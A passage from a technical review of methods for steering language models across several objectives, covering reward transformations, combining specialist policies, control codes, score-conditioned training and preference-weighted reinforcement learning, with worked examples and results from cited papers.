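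Reward models trained on comparisons often do not produce log-probabilities. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, define a response as good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the response's reward minus the reference answer's reward is the log-odds that the response is good, which differs from the log-probability when the response is already likely to be good. If one response beats the reference answer 99% of the time and another 99.9%, training on the raw rewards with β at 1 multiplies the second's probability relative to the first by about ten. Training on the log-probabilities of being good would multiply it by only about 1.01.

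The remedy is to replace the raw reward with

$$u(x,y)=\log\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$$

where y_ref is the reference answer and σ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds into a probability. For harmlessness, the researchers used variants of "I can't answer that" as reference answers. For helpfulness, they used an estimate of the reward that 85% of the starting model's responses fall below.

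In tests with a small version of Google's PaLM 2, models trained on the transformed reward won more comparisons than models trained on the raw reward, at every distance from the starting model. They also made less use of features that the reward models scored too highly, such as lists or advice to see a professional. One of the two judges was a larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons as those reward models, so it could share some of their biases, but the other judge, a prompted language model, gave the same result.

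### Whether weights and attributes combine so simply

The best policy is proportional to π_ref exp(R/β) however the rewards are combined into one number R. But the exponential splits into a separate factor for each objective only when R is a sum with one term per objective. If R is the smaller of two rewards, or if brevity counts only when the answer is correct, the geometric mean of the specialists is generally not the best policy.

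A sum of raw rewards can also be the wrong target. Wang and colleagues compare two responses. The first beats its reference answers 90% of the time on each of two properties, while the second does so 45% of the time on one property and 99% on the other. Their raw rewards add up to the same total, but if the judgements are independent, the first has an 81% chance of being good on both properties and the second about 45%. Summing the transformed rewards favours the first by a factor of 1.8.

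The researchers add the transformed rewards without weights because they see no clear interpretation for weighting them. To shift the emphasis, they change the reference answers instead. If the reference answer for one property is easier to beat, the reward for that property levels off sooner, and training then concentrates on the other. But a weight can be interpreted as an exponent that gives the number of readers who must approve, at least when it is a whole number.

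The Bayesian reading needs independence, but the formula for the best policy does not. Independence here applies to judgements of a fixed text, so helpfulness and harmlessness can still conflict strongly across texts. It can fail when a text is ambiguous. Suppose that half of all readers imagine a nurse asking about a drug dose and find the answer both helpful and harmless, while the other half imagine a troubled teenager and find it neither. Each attribute has a probability of 0.5, so multiplying them gives 0.25, but the actual probability that a reader finds the answer both helpful and harmless is 0.5. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that separate reward models cannot reveal such links between attributes, which is why they have to assume independence.

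Overlapping attributes cause a similar error. If "helpful" and "useful" are practically the same judgement, multiplying their probabilities counts the same evidence twice. This is equivalent to giving helpfulness a larger weight in the reward formula than the user intended.

### Whether the specialists share a reference model and a penalty

If the specialists have different values of β, their geometric mean has exponents wᵢ/βᵢ, and the weights no longer produce the balance the user chose. With equal weights and β values of 0.1 and 0.2, the exponents are 5 and 2.5, so the combination acts as if the weights were two thirds and one third, with a β of about 0.13. A developer who knows the β values can correct for this by making the weights proportional to wᵢβᵢ.

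If the specialists started from different reference models, the weighted geometric mean of those models replaces the single reference. The resulting policy is still optimal, but for an objective that penalises divergence from all the reference models at once. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves that the optimum for this objective is that geometric mean reweighted by the exponentiated reward.

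The exponential form depends on which divergence the penalty uses. If the penalty averages the log-ratio over the reference model's responses instead of the policy's, the best policy's probability for each response is proportional to the reference probability divided by the difference between a constant and the reward. Multiple rewards then no longer contribute separate factors, and the formula no longer matches Bayes' rule. Shi and colleagues show that specialists can still be combined under a broad family of penalties, but the average is geometric only for the usual KL penalty.

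A single preference-conditioned model can also respond less strongly than specialists trained with the same β. Lee and colleagues explain that training adjusts behaviour shared across all settings of w according to the average weights. If two objectives each have an average weight of one half, each reward influences this shared behaviour half as strongly as it would in a specialist.

### Whether training reaches the optimum

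The proof allows the policy to be any distribution over responses. A real network can represent only some distributions, and Korbak and colleagues note that the ideal one may not be among them. The restriction is tighter for methods that don't change the model's parameters. In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adjust only the activations just before the model's output layer, so they can aim only for the reachable policy with the smallest KL divergence from the ideal one.

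Training also often stops before it converges. *Conditioning Predictive Models* observes that an explicit KL penalty often gives much the same result as stopping once the policy has moved a set distance from its starting point. The proof does not cover early stopping, although its result may still be a useful approximation. In either case, the β that describes the finished model may differ from the one in the training settings.

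Small errors in the specialists can become large when they are combined. Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid (2026), in *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition*, prove this with a construction of which the following is one case:

| Response | Specialist 1, ideal | Specialist 1, actual | Specialist 2, ideal | Specialist 2, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
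| B | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| C | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.01 |

Each specialist falls only about 0.09β short of its best possible result. With equal weights, the ideal specialists combine into a policy that splits its responses between A and B and almost never gives C, but the actual specialists combine into one that gives C 83% of the time. Both specialists rarely give C, so the error barely worsens either one's result, but C is the response whose probability differs least between them. Kurennoy and colleagues also show that the damage is limited if no response is much more probable in the combination than under the individual specialists.

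To test whether real specialists behave this badly, Hamidieh and colleagues trained models directly on combined rewards and compared them with combinations of specialists. Most of their models had only 0.6 billion parameters. They combined the specialists token by token, so the results also include the error from that approximation. On mathematics problems, with rewards for correctness and length, the combinations came within 1.3 percentage points of the directly trained models' accuracy and within 15 tokens of their average length. The best single specialist was off by up to 10 points or 88 tokens.

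For rewards from learned reward models, the combinations achieved 78% to 108% of the gain from direct training. For rewards based on simple rules, such as vocabulary diversity, the gains were too small at the standard strength. The training methods there ignored the overall scale of the reward, so a model trained on a combined reward moved about as far from the reference model as a specialist did, but the specialists' changes partly cancelled when averaged. Increasing γ to compensate brought the gain to 83% to 100% of that from direct training.

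The results were weaker for specialists trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of compared responses without generating new ones. After the same adjustment of strength, their combinations earned rewards similar to those of the directly trained models. But the combination came closer than the untrained reference model to the directly trained model's distribution in only 13 of 32 cases.

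## Training on labelled text: control codes and target scores

Training on labelled text can teach a single model to write text with given attributes. The developer puts a label listing each training text's attributes before the text and trains the model to predict the next token as usual. Because the label is part of the context, the model learns p(y | a), the distribution of texts y that carry the label a. A user then supplies the desired label, and the model continues from it.

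### Control codes

Keskar and colleagues trained CTRL this way in 2019, with 1.63 billion parameters and 140 gigabytes of text. They needed no annotators, because the labels came from the source of each text, such as Wikipedia, a Reddit forum or a collection of product reviews. The loss is the ordinary one with the code c added to the context:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_i \log p_\theta(x_i\mid x_{<i},\,c)$$

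A prompt can use several codes in a row. When a rating of 5.0 followed the reviews code, the model praised a hair product, and when the rating was 1.0, it complained about a flimsy case. Web addresses also worked as codes. The researchers made up a CNN address for a story about a US president meeting the British prime minister and changed only the year. The model wrote about George W. Bush for 2007, Barack Obama for 2014 and Donald Trump for 2018.

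The model can also rank the likely sources of a text. By Bayes' rule, the probability p(c | x) of a control code c given a text x is proportional to p(x | c) p(c), so the ranking comes from comparing the text's probability under each code. Small changes to the text could change the ranking. The top source for "Global warming is a lie." was a forum for unpopular opinions, but without the full stop it was a forum for simple explanations.

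These labels limit what a user can request. CTRL had about 50 codes. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) compared it with another method on seven topics, and two of them, military and space, had no matching code. The strength of a code also can't be adjusted. Its exponent in Bayes' rule is always one, so the horror code produces text about as frightening as the horror texts in the training data. Combinations of codes sometimes worked without any training examples of the combination. The code for a politics forum followed by a French opening produced a French political post, although Keskar and colleagues found no such text in the training data. They showed only a couple of these combinations, so it is unclear how often they work.

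### Attribute scores

A text's source is a poor guide to how helpful or funny it is, so *SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used scores as labels. The researchers first trained a model on human ratings of assistant conversations to predict seven attributes, including quality, toxicity, humour and helpfulness, each from 0 to 9. They used this model to relabel the rated conversations and to label a larger dataset that had no such ratings. They then trained a language model to write each response given the prompt and a label such as "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9". Finally, they sampled new responses with quality set to 9, labelled each response with the scores it actually received, and trained on those too.

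To test control, they gave a 43-billion-parameter model 100 prompts chosen from attempts to provoke inappropriate responses. As the requested toxicity rose from 0 to 3, 6 and 9, the average score from a separate toxicity classifier rose from 0.063 to 0.086, 0.096 and 0.104. This is a total increase of only about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The humour setting had a more abrupt effect. When asked for a joke, the model told one with humour set to 9, but at 6 or below it replied that it didn't know any.

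Next-token prediction gives the model no feedback on whether its own responses match the requested scores. *HelpSteer2* (2024) notes this gap and adds a training stage, SteerLM 2.0. The model writes several responses to each prompt, and training moves their probabilities towards P(y | a, x), the probability of response y given attributes a and prompt x. This target is calculated with Bayes' rule, using a reward model to estimate the probability that a response has those attributes. *Controllable Preference Optimization*, which also puts target scores in the prompt, adds a stage of direct preference optimisation that treats the response closer to the targets as the better one in each pair.

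The training loss also has no term equivalent to the KL penalty. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), a re-implementation of SteerLM drifted far from its starting model and had very high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. That version differed from the original in several ways, so the result shows that such drift can happen but not that it is typical.

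### From weights to target scores

In SteerLM, the user chooses the target scores. *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) instead has the user state a vector of preference weights, so it needs a rule to convert those weights into target scores.

To relabel an existing dataset for training, the researchers score every response with reward models and normalise each reward to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. They round each response's scores to one decimal place and add them to its prompt, with a text marker before each score. If a response is 1.2 standard deviations above average on harmlessness and 0.4 below on helpfulness, its prompt ends with 1.2 and −0.4. The model trains on both good and bad responses, because a bad response is a correct example of a low score.

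Suppose now that a user gives the weights w. The obvious rule sets each target at the fraction w_i of the way from the lowest to the highest score in the training data. With equal weights, it requests mediocre scores on both objectives even if the model could do better. Yang and colleagues instead solve a small optimisation problem. Let z_i be the score on objective i, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They choose

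$$\max_{z}\;\sum_i w_i z_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Big(\sum_i z_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}\le 1$$

and convert each z_i back to the scale of its reward. The constraint stands in for the Pareto front, and p sets its shape. For two objectives and p = 2, the assumed front is a quarter circle, and the solution is z_i = w_i divided by the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For weights of 0.8 and 0.2 this gives 0.97 and 0.24, the same numbers as the direction in Directional Preference Alignment, but here they are targets to hit.

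When p is infinite, the assumed front is a square. The objectives no longer conflict, and the best choice is the maximum on everything, whatever the weights. To keep the user's choice relevant, the researchers adjust this solution. With N objectives, an objective whose weight is at least 1/N gets the maximum target, and any other gets z_i = N w_i. On a scale from 0 to 10, the three rules request:

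| Weights | Proportional rule | p = 2 | p = ∞, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 5 and 5 | 7.1 and 7.1 | 10 and 10 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 8 and 2 | 9.7 and 2.4 | 10 and 4 |
| (1, 0) | 10 and 0 | 10 and 0 | 10 and 0 |

The rules for p = 2 and p = ∞ gave nearly identical results, and both did better than the proportional rule. The researchers chose p = ∞ for its simplicity. None of the rules uses the measured front, so the targets depend on an assumption about its shape.

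The conversion also loses some of the meaning of the weights. In a weighted sum, a weight of zero means that the objective doesn't matter to the user. All three rules turn it into a request for the lowest score in the training data, so a user who cares only about harmlessness ends up asking for an unhelpful answer. With three objectives, the adjusted rule gives the maximum target to every weight of at least one third. Weights of (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.4, 0.6, 0) therefore produce the same prompt, although the two users rank the first two objectives in opposite order.

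Yang and colleagues tested the method on a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. On helpfulness against harmlessness, it produced a better Pareto front than specialist models trained by reinforcement learning at five settings of the weights. It took 54 GPU hours in its basic form and 153 with two rounds of extra data, compared with 1,477 for the specialists. In principle, training directly on the weighted reward should do at least as well, so the specialists had probably not reached their optimum, or the KL penalty held them back. On summaries, the researchers suggest that the initial fine-tuning had already made the specialists' starting model less faithful to the posts. Yang and colleagues used the same reward models to label the training text and score the results, so later researchers re-scored the method's outputs with reward models it had not seen. Lee and colleagues report that reinforcement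 learning with weights in the prompt performed much better than the other single-model methods in their comparison.

### Return-conditioned reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has a version of the same method. It can label each action in an agent's past behaviour with the *return*, which is the total reward from that point to the end of the task. *RvS* (2021) describes a common framework for such methods, in which the label can be a return or a goal that the agent reached.

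In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) wrote each stretch of behaviour as a sequence of returns, states and actions, and trained a model with a language model's architecture to predict the actions. At test time, the user sets a target return, and the software reduces it by each reward the agent collects. When a language model is scored only at the end of its response, the target stays the same throughout.

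One of their examples was finding the shortest path through a graph, where the agent loses one point for every step until it reaches the goal. The training data consisted only of random walks. When the researchers asked for the highest possible return, the model produced shortest paths. Some of the walks had reached the goal quickly by luck, and their labels distinguished them from the rest.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the model does more than imitate the best part of its data by comparing it with plain imitation of the top 10%, 25% or 40%. On most tasks, the model performed about as well as the best of these. On one dataset for a simulated walking robot, it scored 74.0, while imitating the top 25% scored 80.9. The advantage of the labels is that nobody has to find the right cut-off by trial, and one model can imitate any level of performance.

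*Pareto Conditioned Networks* (Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé, 2022) extended the method to several objectives. The network received the state, a desired return for each objective and a desired number of remaining steps, and learned to predict which action had led to that outcome. Unlike the Decision Transformer, it collected its own data. The researchers repeatedly took a non-dominated outcome from the data, raised the target on one objective by at most one standard deviation, and had the network attempt the new target. They kept a limited set of attempts, favouring those that were near the front of non-dominated outcomes and far from one another.

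In a well-known test, a submarine chooses between ten treasures, and the more valuable ones take more fuel to reach. The ten outcomes form a front that curves inwards, so a weighted sum can select only its two ends. Pareto Conditioned Networks found all ten, because a target can be any point on the front. The method was also tested on the Minecart game using hypervolume, which measures the volume of outcomes that the results match or beat. It scored 198, while two other methods designed to find the whole front each scored 124.

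### Asking for a score and maximising it

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out what these methods learn with unlimited data. Let μ be the policy that produced the data. The probability of action a in state s, given a target return g, is

$$\pi(a\mid s,g)=\mu(a\mid s)\,\frac{P_\mu(g\mid s,a)}{P_\mu(g\mid s)}$$

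The formula is Bayes' rule. It starts from the old behaviour and raises the probability of actions that were often followed by the requested return. It also describes CTRL, SteerLM and Rewards-in-Context if we treat a whole response as the action and a label as the return.

The three-response example used for the KL penalty shows how training on target scores differs from maximising a reward. The full answer scored 2 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, the cautious answer 1.5 and 1, and the refusal 0 and 2. If the labels are exact and the reference model wrote the training data, a request for 1.5 and 1 always produces the cautious answer, because no other response has those scores. The policy trained with equal weights and β at 1 gives the cautious answer only 36% of the time, because it still gives the other two some probability. When several responses match the target scores, the model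 produces them in the same relative proportions as in the training data.

In the example, no text scores 2 on both objectives, so the formula gives zero divided by zero when those scores are requested. The output then depends on how the network generalises from nearby labels. The adjusted rule in Rewards-in-Context produces this kind of request at equal weights, because it sets both targets to the highest score.

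Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured the gap between requested and actual results for agents given a target reward and a target safety cost. They fixed the reward target at the return of the best examples in the data and varied the cost target. The agents exceeded the cost target on some tasks, stayed far below it on others, and on the rest did one or the other depending on the setting. The researchers prove that the gap consists of a small bias and a random part that shrinks with the square root of the number of training examples. The proof assumes that outcomes are nearly predictable and that the data include some examples at the requested pair of scores, so it does not cover unreachable pairs. To correct for the gap, the researchers adjust the target. They try a few settings cautiously, fit a curve from requested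 to actual results, and pick the setting with the best reward among those that are safe with high probability.

Few responses score highly on several objectives at once. If one response in ten is very helpful and one in ten is very harmless, one in a hundred is both when the two traits are independent, and fewer are when they conflict. Yang and colleagues found that the scores in their dialogue data clustered in the middle, with few examples near the front, so they added rounds in which the model generated its own training data. Each prompt requested the maximum on every objective except one, whose target was random. They discarded any response that failed to exceed the 70th percentile on at least one objective and trained on the rest. These rounds improved the front, although the version without them already covered much of it.

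Useful returns can also be far rarer than in this example. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a task with no randomness in its outcomes where useful returns occur less than once in 10^(H/2) attempts, where H is the number of steps. A method based on Q-functions can learn the task from individual steps, but return-conditioned learning needs examples of whole attempts that went well. In general, it also cannot join the good beginning of one attempt to the good ending of another.

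**Noisy scores.** Within a single response, a language model's actions have predictable results, which suits this method, but human ratings add uncertainty. Suppose one style of answer always gets 8 out of 10, while another gets 10 from one rater in ten and 0 from everyone else. A model trained on these ratings and asked for a 10 will choose the second style, because the first never scored 10, and its average score will be 1. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe the general form of this problem and note that a lower target would fix it.

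In another of their cases, no target score produces the policy with the highest average. Action A scores 1 point with probability 0.9 and action B with probability 0.1, but B appears nine times as often in the data. A and B are therefore equally common among the attempts that scored, so a model asked for 1 point chooses each half the time and averages 0.5. Always choosing A would average 0.9.

Predicted scores avoid much of this problem, because a fixed model gives the same response the same score every time. Dong and colleagues replaced human ratings with predicted ones and used GPT-4 to judge their model's answers to 80 questions. The model's total score rose from 98.1% to 102.7% of ChatGPT's. They attribute the gain to less noise and a common standard across raters. GPT-4 judged the general quality of the answers, so the scores do not show whether the model followed its labels more closely.

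### Control through a separate channel

The model receives all these labels in the same text sequence as everything else it reads. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Steerable by Design* that this makes control fragile, and they build a model with a separate input for labels.

Their argument starts from an ordinary language model, which has to guess what kind of text it is continuing. Let h be the text so far and k the kind of text. The probability that the next token is v is then

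$$\Pr(v\mid h)=\sum_k \Pr(v\mid h,k)\,\Pr(k\mid h)$$

The second factor is the model's guess about the type of text, and whoever writes the context can influence it. Suppose "lol" has a probability of 0.1 in forum posts and 0.0001 in encyclopedia articles. After a few chatty sentences, the model may give forum posts a probability of 0.9, which makes the probability of "lol" about 0.09. If the model receives the label "encyclopedia", it doesn't have to guess, and the probability is 0.0001. The context still affects the first factor and any property the label doesn't specify.

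Earlier work had conditioned pretraining on a binary label for good or bad text, or on a document's source. Castillo and colleagues wanted labels for almost any topic or style, without choosing them by hand. They started with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's internal activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Theirs came from Google's Gemma 3 and had 65,536 features. They kept 16,261 that were interpretable and neither too rare nor too common, merged near-synonyms and related features into groups, and selected the groups that best covered the training text. This produced 844 control units built from 7,208 features, each with a description in words.

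The label for a passage of about 256 tokens lists some units that are active in it and some that are not. A separate encoder reads the list. The part of the model that writes text can use the encoder's output at every step, but the encoder receives no input from that part. During training, the label describes the passage the model has to predict next, so it contains information that the context lacks, and using it lowers the loss. Splicing documents together strengthened this incentive by making the next passage harder to predict from the context. The model also learns to predict the units of the next passage, and it uses these predictions as labels when nobody is steering.

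Mancelle-3B has three billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens. A smaller model has about 400 million parameters and 2,074 units. A user can steer by supplying examples with and without a concept and taking the difference between their average unit activations, or by writing a one-sentence description, which a trained component translates into units. The chosen direction is then blended with the model's own predictions, in proportions that set the strength of the steering.

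A language model graded the responses from 0 to 2 on how strongly they expressed the concept, how well they followed the instruction and how fluent they were. At the best strength, Mancelle-3B's average concept score was about 1.3 with examples and 1.2 with a description. By the researchers' count, it successfully steered 37 concepts with examples and 33 with descriptions, out of 50. They compared it with Pythia-2.8B, an older model of similar size, after fine-tuning that model on the same steered conversations:

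| Model and control input | Concepts steered, of 50 |
|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, units from examples | 37 |
| Mancelle-3B, units from a description | 33 |
| Pythia-2.8B, instruction in the prompt | 47 |
| Pythia-2.8B, SteerLM-style list of units and levels in the prompt | 33 |

Training Pythia to follow an instruction in the prompt thus steered more concepts than the separate channel did. Without that training, Pythia responded less strongly than Mancelle-3B to all four steering methods tested on it, including prompts and adapters. Mancelle-3B was trained on less than 5% as many tokens as Qwen2.5-3B or SmolLM3-3B. It expressed concepts about as strongly as those models did when prompted, but its responses were worse overall. The 400-million-parameter model gave a cleaner comparison because the researchers also trained an ordinary model of nearly the same size on the same data. The version with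 the control channel had a clearly better combination of steering strength and quality.

The channel's main advantage was robustness. When the researchers added text or optimised inputs designed to cancel the steering, Mancelle-3B kept most of the steering effect, while models with the request in the prompt generally lost more. Attacks that directly changed the model's internal activations weakened the channel about as much as they weakened other methods.

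Each test steered the model towards a single concept, so the results do not show how the channel would handle two conflicting concepts. The units are also either active or inactive, so a user who wants slightly more formality has to adjust the strength of the blend. On a broad test of knowledge, Mancelle-3B answered 35.0% of questions correctly, compared with 38.6% for Pythia. Castillo and colleagues attribute the lower score to repeating the training data, which they reused almost ten times to reduce labelling. Labelling enough text to avoid repetition would have taken about half as much computation as pretraining.

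## Training one model on many preference vectors

Training on labelled text teaches a model to reproduce responses with the requested scores. Reinforcement learning can instead train the model to maximize the weighted reward for whatever weights the prompt contains. This applies the conditioned network from the Minecart experiments to language models.

At each training step, the software draws a preference vector w at random and puts it in front of a prompt. The model generates a response, and reward models score it on every objective. They receive the prompt without the weights, so the same response always gets the same scores. The update then makes the response more or less probable after that prefix, depending on its weighted score, and the next prompt comes with different weights. If p is the distribution of the sampled weights, the goal is

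$$\max_{\theta}\;\;\mathbb{E}_{w\sim p}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,w)}\big[w\cdot r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,w)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters. The inner part is the usual goal for one set of weights, and the outer average covers all of them. A model that ignored the prefix would learn the best policy for the average weights, because the reward is linear in w. It can earn more by using the prefix, and this extra reward is all that trains it to follow the weights.

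Writing the preference weights into the prompt requires no change to the network. The main alternative, building them into the parameters, has given better control in some tests. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts both approaches to a different input, the level of risk the model should take.

### Ranking pairs by weighted reward

Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, use the weighted reward only to compare responses. Their method, MO-ODPO, generates two responses to each prompt and computes both weighted scores. The higher-scoring response becomes the winner y⁺ and the other the loser y⁻. The model then trains on the loss from direct preference optimisation:

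$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x,w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x,w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

In the formula for the best policy, β times a log-ratio equals the weighted reward plus a constant. The expression in brackets is therefore the difference in weighted reward that the current policy implies. Training increases this difference in the winner's favour.

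Changing the weights can reverse the ranking of two responses. Of the invented replies to the hunting question, the refusal (C) scores 7.4 and the list with legal cautions (B) scores 6.4 when harmlessness has a weight of 0.8, but at equal weights C scores 5 and B scores 7. If one response is better on both objectives, it ranks higher at any weights, so the model can't learn from that pair how to follow the weights. Lee and colleagues' reward models for harmlessness and helpfulness ranked most pairs in opposite orders, so most of their pairs were informative.

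Gupta and colleagues trained two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 on dialogue, with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, and on summarizing Reddit posts, with rewards for quality and for being factually supported by the post. They rescaled all rewards to roughly 0 to 1 and tested eleven settings of the weights. MO-ODPO dominated every other method except one, which trains a separate model on each objective with the same loss and then merges the models' parameters. That method scored higher on each single objective and covered a wider range, but MO-ODPO achieved better trade-offs in between.

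The model most directly comparable to MO-ODPO used the same prefix and sampled weights but trained on the weighted reward itself. Its responses varied less with the weights than MO-ODPO's did. Gemini 1.0 Ultra judged responses with the two objectives weighted 0.8 and 0.2, and then the reverse. MO-ODPO won more often than every other method tested, by 3% to 15%, with the smallest margin against this model.

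One example shows how hard such differences are to judge. Both models were asked how to use a fake identity to get a job as a bank teller, with a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness. MO-ODPO advised against it and listed the risks, while the model trained on the weighted reward suggested making up skills and qualifications. Gupta and colleagues consider the first answer a good balance, but the second may follow the stated weights just as closely.

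Lee and colleagues could not reproduce MO-ODPO's wide range of trade-offs. They reimplemented the method on the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, training only adapters, and the responses barely changed with the preference weights even after additional epochs. They suspect that the method depends on how much the base model's responses already vary, and they point out that the original work trained all the parameters of a larger model. Size alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since Gupta and colleagues also got good results with their smaller model.

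*COS-DPO* (Ren, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) is an offline version of this method that learns from existing comparisons without generating responses. It uses a dataset that labels the better response separately for each objective. It computes one loss per objective, weights the losses by w, and averages over randomly drawn weights. Suppose harmlessness favours C, helpfulness favours B, and the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The loss is lowest when the model implies an 80% chance that C is better. MO-ODPO would instead label C as better every time, and its loss would keep falling as the model's implied preference for C grew.

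Ren and colleagues feed the weights to two small networks rather than writing them as text. The networks produce a mask that rescales eight trained vectors placed in front of the prompt. On a seven-billion-parameter model, training took 2.4 hours, compared with 26 hours for eleven separate models, and the hypervolumes were practically equal (0.1689 and 0.1687). The hypervolumes measure how well the models predict comparisons in the test data, so they are weak evidence about the text the models would write.

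### Tying the rewards to the weights

Multi-Objective Control, or MOC, is the method of He and colleagues that treats the preference vector partly as a target. Alongside the weighted reward, it uses the penalty

$$\max\!\big(0,\;\mathrm{MSE}(\bar r,\,w)-0.1\big)$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the model's average normalised rewards and the entries of w. At each update, the method chooses how much the reward and the penalty count by looking for the mixture with the smallest combined gradient. In theory, this mixture improves both goals whenever some direction does. Computing it exactly would take several passes through the network, so He and colleagues solve a cheaper approximation.

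The normalisation makes the targets low. It subtracts a reward's running mean, divides by two standard deviations and adds one, so an average reward becomes 1. A weight of 0.5 then corresponds to a reward one standard deviation below average, and a weight of zero to a reward two standard deviations below. The penalty never pulls a reward above its running average, so only the weighted reward can push it higher.

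He and colleagues trained the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a single A6000 GPU, using eleven fixed preference vectors from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1. On humour and helpfulness, MOC reached a hypervolume of 14.2, compared with 6.8 for specialists and 6.7 for Rewards-in-Context. The gap was smaller on harmlessness and helpfulness, where MOC reached 10.2, specialists 9.0 and Rewards-in-Context 9.3. The specialists covered only five weight settings, which puts them at a disadvantage on hypervolume.

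MOC's results also followed the order of the weights perfectly on both pairs, as did the specialists'. MOC's order stayed perfect for four random sets of weights not used in training. With two objectives, any new weights lie between two trained settings because the training weights included both extremes. Control was less reliable with three objectives. The rank correlation between weights and rewards (1 is a perfect match, and about 0 is no relation) averaged 0.66 for MOC and 0.33 for Rewards-in-Context.

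To test the two parts of the goal, the researchers removed each in turn, this time with a Qwen2.5 model of similar size:

| Training goal | Hypervolume | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted reward and penalty | 10.9 | 0.96 |
| Weighted reward only | 6.3 | 0.56 |
| Penalty only | 1.9 | 0.02 |

The improvement came from combining the weighted reward with the penalty. The weighted reward alone gave partial control, and the penalty alone gave none, even though it is the term that ties the rewards to the requested weights.

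### Which weights to train on

He and colleagues sampled weights from a fixed list, but most methods draw them from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces non-negative numbers that sum to one. Its symmetric form has a single parameter, α. Values below 1 favour lopsided weights, 1 makes every combination of weights equally likely, and values above 1 favour balanced weights.

The choice of α affects which shortcuts a model can take during training. Take the four replies to the hunting question again, and ignore the KL penalty. One shortcut is to give the list with legal cautions (B) whatever the weights are. Another is to switch between the plain list (A) and the refusal (C) and never give B. The table shows how much weighted reward each shortcut loses on average compared with always giving the best reply:

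| α | Harmlessness weights between 0.2 and 0.8 | Loss from always giving B | Loss from giving only A or C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 60% | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 96% | 0.06 | 0.87 |

If training uses mostly balanced weights, a model can ignore the weights with almost no drop in its training score. Using mostly lopsided weights is also a problem, because the model's score then drops only a little if it never learns to compromise between the objectives.

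Gupta and colleagues observed both failures. In dialogue, a low α produced a model that was either helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. In summarization, a high α produced nearly the same trade-off at every setting. They got their best results with an α of 1 for dialogue and 0.7 for summarization.

Lee and colleagues found a similar contrast between two pairs of objectives on dialogue data. An α of 5 was the best of three fixed settings for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humour and helpfulness, where the range of trade-offs collapsed. Sampling lopsided weights with an α of 0.5 restored much of that range.

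The strength of the conflict may explain the difference. If two objectives conflict strongly, a small change around equal weights can alter which response is best, but if they conflict less, the best response may stay the same until the weights are very unequal. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the reward models agreed on about 26% of pairs for harmlessness and helpfulness, and on 36% to 38% for humour and helpfulness. These figures fit the explanation, but two combinations of objectives are not enough to confirm it.

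With unlimited capacity and training, the distribution of sampled weights would not matter as long as it covered all of them, because the model could learn the best policy for each. A real model shares its parameters across all the weights, so an improvement at some settings can make others worse. Lee and colleagues prove that maximising the average can then come at the expense of performance in a rarely sampled region. Suppose 10% of the sampled weights are hard, and a change to the model adds 0.5 to the weighted reward on the other 90% but subtracts 0.5 on the hard ones. The average rises by 0.4, so maximising it favours the change.

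### Moving the distribution during training

Lee and colleagues' method, MAESTRO, adjusts the distribution as the model learns. It replaces the average over a fixed distribution with

$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{\alpha}\;\;\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\big[J_w(\theta)\big]$$

where J_w is the model's average weighted reward at weights w, and α now has one entry per objective. An adversary, which is simply a rule for updating α, searches for weights at which the model does badly, and the model trains on those weights. One round has five steps:

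1. The model responds to eight prompts, each with weights drawn from the current distribution. At the start, α is (1, 1), so all weights are equally likely.
2. The reward models score the responses. For each objective, the software compares a response's score with the other seven and converts it into a number between 0 and 1. This prevents an objective with large raw scores from dominating the search.
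3. The weighted sum of these numbers gives each response a relative score R.
4. The software raises or lowers each entry of α according to whether larger weights on that objective went with low or high values of R.
5. The model responds to 64 further prompts with weights from the new distribution, and trains on the raw weighted rewards.

The fourth step uses the formula

$$\alpha_i\leftarrow\alpha_i\,e^{-\eta g_i},\qquad g_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(R_j-\bar R)\big(\log w_{j,i}-\mathbb{E}[\log w_i]\big)$$

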